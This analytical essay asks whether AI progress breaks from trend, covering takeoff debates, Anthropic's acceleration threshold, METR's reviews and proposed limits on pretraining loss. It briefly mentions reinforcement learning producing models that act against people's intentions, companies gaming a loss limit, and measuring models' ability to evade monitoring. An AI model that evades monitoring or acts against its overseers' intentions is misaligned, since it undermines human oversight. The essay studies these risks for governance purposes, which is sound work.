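Bayes' rule is the standard way to calculate how much a piece of evidence should change someone's mind:

new odds of a break = old odds × P(evidence if there was a break) / P(evidence if there wasn't)

In this invented example, progress broke from its trend in one field out of five, so the odds of a break before considering any evidence are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Experts are surprised in 90 percent of the fields with a break. They are also surprised in 60 percent of the fields without one, because many of them don't follow the data and steady progress can still reach a famous milestone. Careful measurement detects a robust departure from the trend in 80 percent of the fields with a break and gives a false alarm in 5 percent of the others.

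| Evidence | Chance if there was a break | Chance if there wasn't | Odds multiplied by | New probability of a break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts surprised | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 27% |
| Experts not surprised | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 6% |
| Robust measured departure | 0.8 | 0.05 | 16 | 80% |
| No robust departure | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 5% |

Expert surprise raises the probability of a trend break from 20 to 27 percent, while a robust measurement raises it to 80 percent. It would take seven independent surprises to match one robust measurement, and surprises in AI are seldom independent. A lack of surprise is more informative here than surprise, because experts are surprised so often that its absence is decent evidence that the trend did not break.

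These results depend heavily on how often each kind of evidence appears without a break. Suppose we count a result as a surprise only if a well-calibrated forecaster who extends the trend gave it less than a 10 percent chance. Such surprises might occur in 10 percent of the fields without a break, instead of 60 percent. If they still occurred in 90 percent of the fields with a break, each would multiply the odds of a break by nine. A measured departure from the trend would only double the odds if researchers chose the curve after seeing the result and false alarms rose from 5 to 40 percent.

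The calculation so far estimates whether a break has already happened. To forecast the next one, we also need to know how often one break follows another. Suppose the chance of a break in the next three years is 30 percent in a field that has just had one and 15 percent in a field that hasn't. Before any evidence comes in, the overall chance of a break in the next three years is 18 percent. Expert surprise raises it to 19 percent, and a robust measurement of a recent break raises it to 27 percent.

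### Arguing from continuity

The case for simply extending the trend also has three premises:

1. Large jumps are rare in the things people care about and work to improve.
2. AI is like other technologies in this respect.
3. We know which line to extend, and what level on it corresponds to the capability in question.

Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, reported that AI Impacts had examined eleven arguments for a jump in AI progress and found none convincing. AI Impacts also had a theoretical reason to expect smooth progress in what people value. Suppose a gun became a hundred times more useful once its bullets flew faster than 500 meters per second. Manufacturers would be willing to spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to make one. Buyers would then pay much more for the better gun, so bullet speed might jump while value for money hardly did. Nuclear weapons seem to fit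 this pattern, because they were a huge jump in explosive power per kilogram but not obviously per dollar.

One objection is that the rarity of jumps is weak evidence about AGI because AGI would be the first of its kind. AI Impacts excluded measures that start from zero, such as the number of roller coasters, where the first one counts as infinitely many years' worth of progress. It argues that such measures are rarely important, and that if AGI suddenly had an ability that could transform the economy, older and broader measures would jump too, such as how well people can turn resources into profit. This seems right for the economy as a whole, but a new ability could still matter a great deal before it affected a measure that broad.

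Yudkowsky expects AI to be different mainly because of human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees are closely related and have similar brains, but only humans have built nuclear plants. He concludes that a small change in design can greatly widen what a mind can do. AI Impacts answered that evolution selected for survival and social success, not for science or engineering. It added that it is unclear whether humans are so far ahead at what evolution did select for. Some of our success may also come from language and sharing ideas rather than individual intelligence.

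Christiano argues that companies are trying to make AI useful, whereas evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness. He therefore expects that before companies build any very powerful system, they will build a slightly worse one that is nearly as valuable. Yudkowsky replies that a system with 95 percent of the necessary parts may have far less than 95 percent of the effect, just as chimpanzees haven't got a tenth of the way to the Moon. Technology has advanced both gradually and suddenly. Early steam engines could only pump water, and inventors improved them over many decades, but the atomic bomb was a huge leap from the start.

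Even if a trend continues, it may not show what future AI will be able to do. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that a line that has been straight for many years often stays straight for another year or two. But it argues that nobody knows which level of a measure such as perplexity corresponds to which real-world ability. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a humanlike computer would need to perform 10 trillion operations per second. He projected that a $10 million supercomputer would reach this speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. The trend in computing power held up well, but humanlike AI didn't arrive with the supercomputers.

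Yudkowsky considers Moravec's forecast of AI a failure. Christiano thinks Moravec was mainly forecasting cheap computers, which would make him one of the most accurate forecasters of his time. Yudkowsky's objection is weaker when the trend line measures the thing being forecast, such as a benchmark score, and strongest when someone uses a benchmark to predict effects on society.

### Which trend was the smooth one?

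Yudkowsky also objects more generally to arguments from smooth trends. The world contains thousands of series, and some will have stayed smooth through any event, so someone can always find one afterwards and say that the event was on trend. But nobody knew beforehand which series to watch. He predicted that if the world changed completely in a few years, people would fit a hyperbola to data that included the last three years and say that nothing had departed from it.

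There is some truth to this. The jumps in warship size vanished when the trend was fitted with a hyperbola. Christiano also revised his estimate of how far AlphaGo Zero was ahead of the Go trend, from about six years to about ten later in the same conversation. He still considered this weak evidence about general AI.

He replied that he makes his predictions in advance and that Yudkowsky hardly makes any. He offered to bet on any quantity Yudkowsky chose. Yudkowsky declined most of these offers because he often had no better short-term forecast than the trend line. He said that in 2015 he could have expected some breaks in a large collection of series, but couldn't have known that Go would be the one to break. A bet on the number of breaks would have been a fair test, but the two never agreed on a list of series.

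Yudkowsky and Christiano did find one question on which they differed. In late 2021 Yudkowsky gave at least a 16 percent chance that AI would be capable of Olympiad gold by the end of 2025. Christiano first said 4 percent, then raised his estimate to 8 after looking through past exams. AI reached the gold standard in July 2025. That result doubles the odds in favor of Yudkowsky's way of thinking over Christiano's, which is real but limited evidence.

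### Hanson and Yudkowsky on AlphaGo Zero

In 2008, long before his debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky debated abrupt AI progress with the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson expected AI to change the world gradually, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions had, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. The two men used the word "foom" for the scenario they disagreed about, in which one AI system rapidly outgrows the rest of the world.

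They returned to the subject after AlphaGo. On his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson argued that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements. A single idea can transform one product, but it matters much less to a nation, which combines the work of many firms. A Go program is like a product, so a sudden gain in Go is not unusual. AGI would have to perform nearly every mental task in an economy, so he expected it to progress more like a nation.

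In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counted AlphaGo Zero, the next version of AlphaGo, as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson over rapid AI gains. As he understood Hanson, AI's need for a lot of accumulated human knowledge and many specialized parts from different companies should prevent such gains. AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and played better without it. One laboratory built it, and its design was simpler than its predecessors', with one network instead of two. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never seriously threatening professionals to being far beyond them, without any program redesigning itself.

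Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools, such as sorting methods and linear regression, that outdo people at particular tasks. He considered AlphaGo Zero another such tool. In his experience, software that does many different things is complicated because it has to combine many tools, and finding another good tool doesn't change that.

Yudkowsky admitted that he wouldn't have predicted AlphaGo and would have lost money betting against the speed of its gains. He thought reality had turned out to be even further from Hanson's view than his own view was. But a result can favor one theory over another even when it surprises supporters of both. If Yudkowsky's view implied a 10 percent chance of such rapid progress and Hanson's implied 2 percent, the result would multiply the odds of Yudkowsky's view over Hanson's by five. Neither had published a probability,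 so the real factor is unknown.

Later events fit Yudkowsky's view better on generality and Hanson's better on competition. Language models learn programming, mathematics and translation from one basic training method, while Hanson's account of broad software suggests much more of a patchwork. But no laboratory has stayed far ahead of the rest for long. After OpenAI's models began improving faster in 2024, Anthropic's did too within about a year.

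### What would count against each of them

AI Impacts listed what would change its mind about most of the arguments it rejected. It would expect more jumps around AGI if recent AI progress included at least one substantial jump on a measure that people had already been trying to improve. It hadn't examined recent AI progress closely when it last updated the page in May 2020. The famous mathematics problems solved in 2026 seem to meet both conditions, so by its own test AI Impacts should now consider a jump somewhat more likely. It could object that a count of solved problems has a built-in threshold, but its conditions don't exclude such measures.

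Christiano said that a big break in the relationship between model size and performance would be significant evidence against his view, as would AI systems that seem very clever but add little economic value. The relationship between OpenAI's pretraining loss and model size may have broken in 2026, but outsiders can't check. His best-known prediction is that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At 3 percent growth a year, output takes about 23 years to double, so a four-year doubling would be easy to notice.

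Yudkowsky expects ordinary economic growth to continue until AI is powerful enough to bypass the economy. A four-year doubling of economic output before then would count against his view. He also said he would be wrong if, before that point, a company were preparing to build a factory that could copy itself completely, including its computer chips and solar panels. He would start to have mild doubts if spending on a single AGI project went well past $50 billion.

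Hanson asked for a dataset of software projects showing that some type of AI software produces gains that are unusually large, general and valuable to the economy. With enough data, one could estimate the chance that a small team would build most of the first AGI. This is the most practical of the tests because it doesn't require waiting for the world economy to take off.

### Arguing from slope changes

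Someone can accept that jumps are rare and still doubt that today's rate will last. That argument runs:

1. New methods have changed the rate of progress in AI several times.
2. They will probably do so again, at a time nobody can predict.
3. A forecast should therefore start from the recent rate and leave room for another change.

The changes in rate are better established than their causes. joelbkr, in *Straight lines on graphs*, doubts that reinforcement learning caused the apparent bend in METR's time horizons around 2024. He also notes that horizons have grown at similar rates on very different tasks, including ones that AI is still much worse at, such as operating a computer by looking at the screen. If he is right about the cause, watching for new training methods may not help forecasters predict the next bend, but they can still use the newer rate without knowing what produced it.

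How soon to expect another change is a harder question. Astral Codex Ten suggests Lindy's law for trends that nobody understands. By this rule, a trend that has lasted t years has an even chance of lasting another t, and the chance that it changes within the next s years is

s / (t + s)

Counting from 2019, the usual date for the start of large-scale training, the AI trend has lasted seven years, so the chance of a change within two years is 2/9, or 22 percent. But the Epoch Capabilities Index bent in April 2024. Counting from then, the trend is only two years and eight months old, and the chance rises to 43 percent. Using the rule therefore still requires judgment about when the current trend began. The rule is also meant for people who know nothing about what drives the trend, and AI forecasters know something, such as how fast companies are building data centers.

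The next change could be a slowdown. Aircraft speed records rose through several generations of engines, then stopped at about 3,500 kilometers per hour because nobody would pay for the next generation. But forecasters can easily predict a slowdown too soon. In early 2026, a team from the Wharton business school fitted curves to METR's time horizons and predicted that growth would level off, but the next model released was already above their curve.

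Forecasts become very wide when they allow for the trend to speed up or slow down. If time horizons double every four months for two years, they grow 64-fold. If the doubling time lengthens to seven months after the first year, they grow only 26-fold, and if it shortens to two months, they grow 512-fold. Todd's halfway forecasts show the risk of giving a narrow range, though a twentyfold one may seem too wide to be useful. The range looks less extreme when measured in doublings, from 4.7 to nine.

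This argument has the best support of the three. It doesn't depend on large jumps, which have been uncommon on AI metrics, or on the assumption that a rate that changed in 2024 will now stay fixed.

### Shorter timelines or a self-reinforcing acceleration

A change in slope might happen once, or it might be the first in a series in which each change causes the next. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) applies this distinction to METR's finding that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast. Tom Davidson works at Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI. He separates the claim that AI will soon do all AI research (shorter timelines) from the claim that progress will then keep accelerating until AI is far beyond human ability (an intelligence explosion).

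Suppose each step of progress takes 12 months when AI takes over all the research. If better AI makes every step 20 percent shorter than the one before, the steps take 12, 9.6, 7.7 months and so on. Any number of these steps would fit within 60 months, so progress would speed up without limit within five years unless something else held it back. If discoveries get harder faster than AI gets better, each step might instead take 20 percent longer than the one before, at 12, 14.4 and 17.3 months. AI takes over the research on the same date in both cases, and we can't tell from a doubling of speed measured before that date which series will follow.

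Davidson thinks METR's report is strong evidence for shorter timelines and moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion. To judge the second, he looks at a loop with three stages:

- **More capable AI supplies more research labor.** Davidson found this effect much stronger than he had thought. Anthropic's models had gained about two years' worth of progress on the capability index, and he would have expected that to add much less labor.
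- **More labor adds to total research effort.** Here he changed his mind only slightly. Progress doubled although training compute wasn't growing any faster, so a shortage of compute doesn't make extra labor worthless. But it could still limit the speed-up to several times today's pace.
- **More effort produces more capable AI.** He now thinks this effect is a bit stronger, because METR believes that factors other than AI probably contributed to the faster progress in late 2025.

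Davidson argues that people who doubt AI caused Anthropic's speed-up still can't ignore it. If AI supplied little extra labor, the same effort must have produced more progress than before, unless hiring or the compute for experiments also sped up. That inference is sound, but the extra progress doesn't have to mean a stronger feedback loop. If Anthropic adopted a better training method in 2025, the same effort would have produced more progress for a while, and the gain might not repeat.

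Overall, he writes, "It could still go either way", but he adds that automating AI research would make progress much faster even without an explosion. Christiano's smooth view also allows for acceleration. In 2021 he guessed that progress would be perhaps twice as fast once AI did most of the research, and that each doubling after that would take less time than the last. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether slower versions of the same process would come first, not about whether AI could become very fast.

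### Which one matters for which purpose

| Question | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|
| When will AI reach a given capability? | Breaks in the plain trend |
| Have AI methods improved? | Breaks in the input-adjusted trend |
| Will an institution be ready? | What its own decision-makers expect |
| Could one group get far ahead of everyone else? | The gap between the leader and its rivals |
| How far should we trust a group's next forecast? | The size and direction of its past errors |

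Anyone predicting a date needs to know about trend breaks, because they change the projection. Suppose a system scores 40 on a test and gains 5 points a year, so that it would reach 80 in eight years. A jump of 20 points now, or a doubling of the yearly gain, would cut that to four years. Whether experts expected the change does not affect this calculation.

Readiness, by contrast, depends on what people expected rather than on whether the trend broke. Suppose an examination board needs two years to redesign its exams so that candidates can't pass them with AI. The trend is steady and AI will be able to pass the current exams in year 5, but the board expects this in year 9. It therefore starts the redesign in year 7 and finishes four years late. If the trend had broken and brought the date forward to year 3, a board that expected year 3 would have been ready on time. The board has to expect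 the right date itself. If AI researchers correctly expected year 5 but nobody at the board listened to them, there would be no expert surprise and the exams would still be out of date.

The risk that one group could gain control over everyone else depends more on the size of its lead than on surprise or the industry's trend. AI Impacts thought such a decisive advantage would arguably require a large jump. Grace wrote, a little more cautiously, that someone could take over the world without a step change in anything, though it seemed less likely. Steady but very fast progress might be enough, since a six-month lead amounts to twice as much capability when everyone is improving twice as fast.

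## Trend breaks and surprises as warning signals

A trend break can change what Anthropic has to do. The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, has been in force since July 8, and one of its thresholds depends on how fast the company's models are improving.

### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

The threshold concerns AI that automates AI research, because this could bring every other danger sooner. Anthropic would cross it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It would also cross it if progress showed "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions:

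1. Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and at twice the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to research. A sustained rate has to cover at least three generations of models.
2. AI's own research and engineering work is plausibly a substantial cause of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

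Doubling refers to total progress, not to researchers' productivity. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much training compute and methods that are three times as efficient, which together are equivalent to a ninefold increase in compute. At double the rate, one year would bring two normal years of progress, equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

This tests for a change in slope, so a jump from one unusually good model wouldn't count unless Anthropic expected the faster rate to last.

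Anthropic has changed the wording twice since February. Its original phrase about compressing two years of progress into one could have meant either faster progress or more productive researchers, so in April Anthropic (2026) explained that it meant faster progress. In July it addressed the harder case where AI does much of the research but progress is no faster than before. For example, if progress would have slowed to half its old rate without AI, and AI keeps it at the old rate, then progress is twice as fast as it would have been, but the trend shows no break.

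Anthropic decided not to count such a case because the two effects might continue to cancel out. But if whatever was slowing progress eased, progress would speed up without any warning from the threshold. Google DeepMind's steady index may be an example, since AI writes most of the lab's code. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Crossing the threshold wouldn't by itself require Anthropic to stop training. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, which analyzes the February version, the main consequence is that Anthropic has to pursue the safety goals it has already published, including keeping logs of all critical AI development work and searching them for threats. Anthropic also has to get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers such models. It promises to delay development only in certain circumstances, such as when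 it has a clear lead and can't make a strong argument that the risk is contained.

### Has Anthropic crossed it?

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, said AI had made research at the company significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The private version was less definite. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

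In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. METR (2026) had made a related criticism in May, when it faulted Anthropic's previous risk report for overlooking that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

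In the same week as METR's November review, Anthropic said in the filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra argued that Anthropic had already met it. METR had found that the rate of progress had doubled and that AI was probably the main reason the faster pace had lasted, and Cotra took these findings to satisfy both conditions.

Her case is strong on the cause, since the policy requires only that AI's role be plausible, but weaker on the rate. METR's range was about 1.3 to 3 times, and dprkay's alternative fit, a jump plus a smaller slope change, would fall short of a doubling. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the Mythos preview, suggests that Anthropic may also have optimized more for its own benchmarks, which would inflate that model's score.

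If the best estimate is 1.97 and the error could go either way, the chance that the true figure exceeds 2 is a little under one half. "Not yet" and "plausibly" both fairly describe that, so the two positions are closer than they sound. The policy doesn't specify how probable a doubling must be before the threshold counts as met, so Anthropic has to decide.

### How long a break takes to detect

Suppose a capability index has been rising by 15 points a year, and models typically score about 3 points above or below the trend line. The rate then doubles to 30 points a year. New models pull away from the old line by 15 points a year, and the time until they stand two scatters above it is

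delay = 2 × scatter / (new rate − old rate)

which is 6/15 of a year, or 4.8 months. The wait is longer if companies seldom release models, because nobody can see the change until there is a model to test. In this table, the rate doubles just after a release:

| Scatter, in points | Two scatters above the old line | First such model, if monthly | First such model, if every four months |
|---|---|---|---|
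| 1.5 | 2.4 months | Month 3 | Month 4 |
| 3 | 4.8 months | Month 5 | Month 8 |
| 6 | 9.6 months | Month 10 | Month 12 |
| 12 | 19.2 months | Month 20 | Month 20 |

Doubling the noise doubles the basic delay. Kinniment and colleagues find that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, so this problem could grow.

Waiting for a wider gap reduces false alarms but takes longer. If the scatter around the trend follows a bell curve, about 2 percent of models on an unchanged trend will score at least two standard deviations above it by chance. Among twenty such models, there is a 37 percent chance of at least one false alarm. Requiring three standard deviations cuts that chance to about 3 percent but increases the basic delay from 4.8 to 7.2 months.

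Anthropic's threshold is even harder to test, because it requires showing that the rate of progress has doubled, not just increased. With a scatter of 3 points, a new line fitted to six monthly models would have an error range of roughly 0.9 to 3.1 times the old rate. With twelve monthly models, the range would still be 1.6 to 2.4. METR's wide range for Anthropic is therefore about what one would expect, and a few more models probably wouldn't settle whether the true figure is 1.9 or 2.1.

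Outsiders also have to wait for the data. METR dates Anthropic's faster progress from October 2025 but published its estimate thirteen months later. In a short evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, METR (2026) had examined whether AI was already dramatically accelerating Anthropic's research, but it wasn't checking compliance with any threshold. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looks only at public models can still argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and that its rate didn't change. The scores of unreleased models make that argument hard to maintain, but only the company has them.

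### Limits on pretraining loss

Developers can apply a limit on the level of a measure without having to decide whether its trend has changed. In November 2026, Pachocki proposed that AI developers agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would commit not to exceed a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. One example of a milestone was a successor to the current practice of monitoring models' written reasoning.

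*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity falls to between about 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. These values correspond to a perplexity of about 2, the uncertainty of a coin toss. At the rate Cotra, Denain and Cunningham measured for OpenAI since February 2026, a developer would cross this range in about seven weeks, compared with eleven months at the earlier rate. A trend break therefore still matters under this kind of limit because it shortens the time available to prepare.

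Kaplan, replying for Anthropic on December 4, called loss an excellent research tool but named three drawbacks of using it as a limit. The most important is that loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives his figures: OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index, against o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped the weaker model first.

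He also thinks a company could make its loss look worse with almost no effort and without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never wrote the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it would give zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite. An auditor would easily spot that trick, but there may be subtler ones.

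Kaplan's remaining objection is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning instead, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for this kind of training and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Loss is also difficult to compare between companies, but the problem is manageable. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers the loss per token. If a passage has a total loss of 840, a model that splits it into 1,200 tokens has a loss of 0.70 per token, while one that splits it into 1,500 has 0.56. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this difference.

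A limit could also create a trend break later. Larsen and colleagues warn that researchers would keep finding better training methods while the limit prevented companies from using them fully. If a company then broke the agreement, or everyone relaxed it, capabilities could rise very quickly towards the level they would have reached without it. Larsen and colleagues still think the proposal would do more good than harm, because even a temporary delay gives people time, and companies could amend the standard as problems appeared.

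Alongside loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures would capture the gains from reinforcement learning, but they rely on the same noisy indices and disputed estimates that make Anthropic's own threshold hard to apply.

Limiting the compute of each training run wouldn't be a good substitute. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10^26 operations, often far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). These included models that advanced the state of the art.

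### Registered forecasts as a trigger

Surprise could also serve as a trigger if people recorded their forecasts in advance. Suppose forecasters give 90 percent intervals for twenty results due in the next six months, such as benchmark scores, and a company agrees to an outside investigation if enough results land above their intervals. If the forecasters are well calibrated, each result has a 5 percent chance of doing so. If the results are also unrelated, at least one of the twenty will land above its interval 64 percent of the time, so one surprise is a poor trigger. Four or more will do so only 1.6 percent of the time.

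In practice, there would be more false alarms. One better training method can raise many scores together, and forecasters have often underestimated AI test scores. If each result had a 20 percent chance of landing above its interval, four or more would do so 59 percent of the time, even if the trend never changed.

A surprise trigger can also fail to go off because people expected the danger. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled didn't surprise Mowshowitz, while the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The same estimate would have set off a trigger based on Greenblatt's forecast but not one based on Mowshowitz's expectations.

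Using a formula for the forecasts would remove some of this arbitrariness. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested six methods on past data in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. Some methods predicted a benchmark score directly from compute or release date, while others first predicted a general measure of ability and then used it to predict the score. But a formula's forecast extrapolates from past data, so a trigger based on it is a test for a trend break, with the rule fixed in advance. Human forecasters can add information that isn't in the data, and they can cover events with no earlier trend, such as AI's first solution to a Millennium problem.

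| | Doubled rate of progress | Limit on pretraining loss | Registered forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Months to detect, longer to measure | One test of each base model | Immediate if one result is enough, slower if several are needed |
| False alarms | A one-off jump can look like a faster rate | A lower loss may not mean a more dangerous model | Common if forecasters expect too little |
| Gaming | The company can choose the index and revise the rule | The company can worsen its loss on purpose | The company can give very wide intervals if it writes the forecasts |
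| Data | Scores of unreleased models | Base models and a shared test text | Public results, or internal ones for earlier warning |

Registered forecasts seem best suited to prompting an investigation, since a false alarm would then do little harm. Limits on loss and capability are better suited to stopping development, because a company can't plan for other people's surprise as it can for a fixed limit. Outsiders would have to write the forecasts or at least hold a copy of them. Anthropic already forecasts the results of future models, and METR saw some of those forecasts during its assessment.

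All three triggers work better if outsiders can see internal data, but Anthropic's policy guarantees that access too late. It requires an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report only after Anthropic concludes that a model crosses the threshold, although the trust that helps govern the company can request a review sooner. Anthropic voluntarily gave METR access in August 2026 and could decline individual requests.
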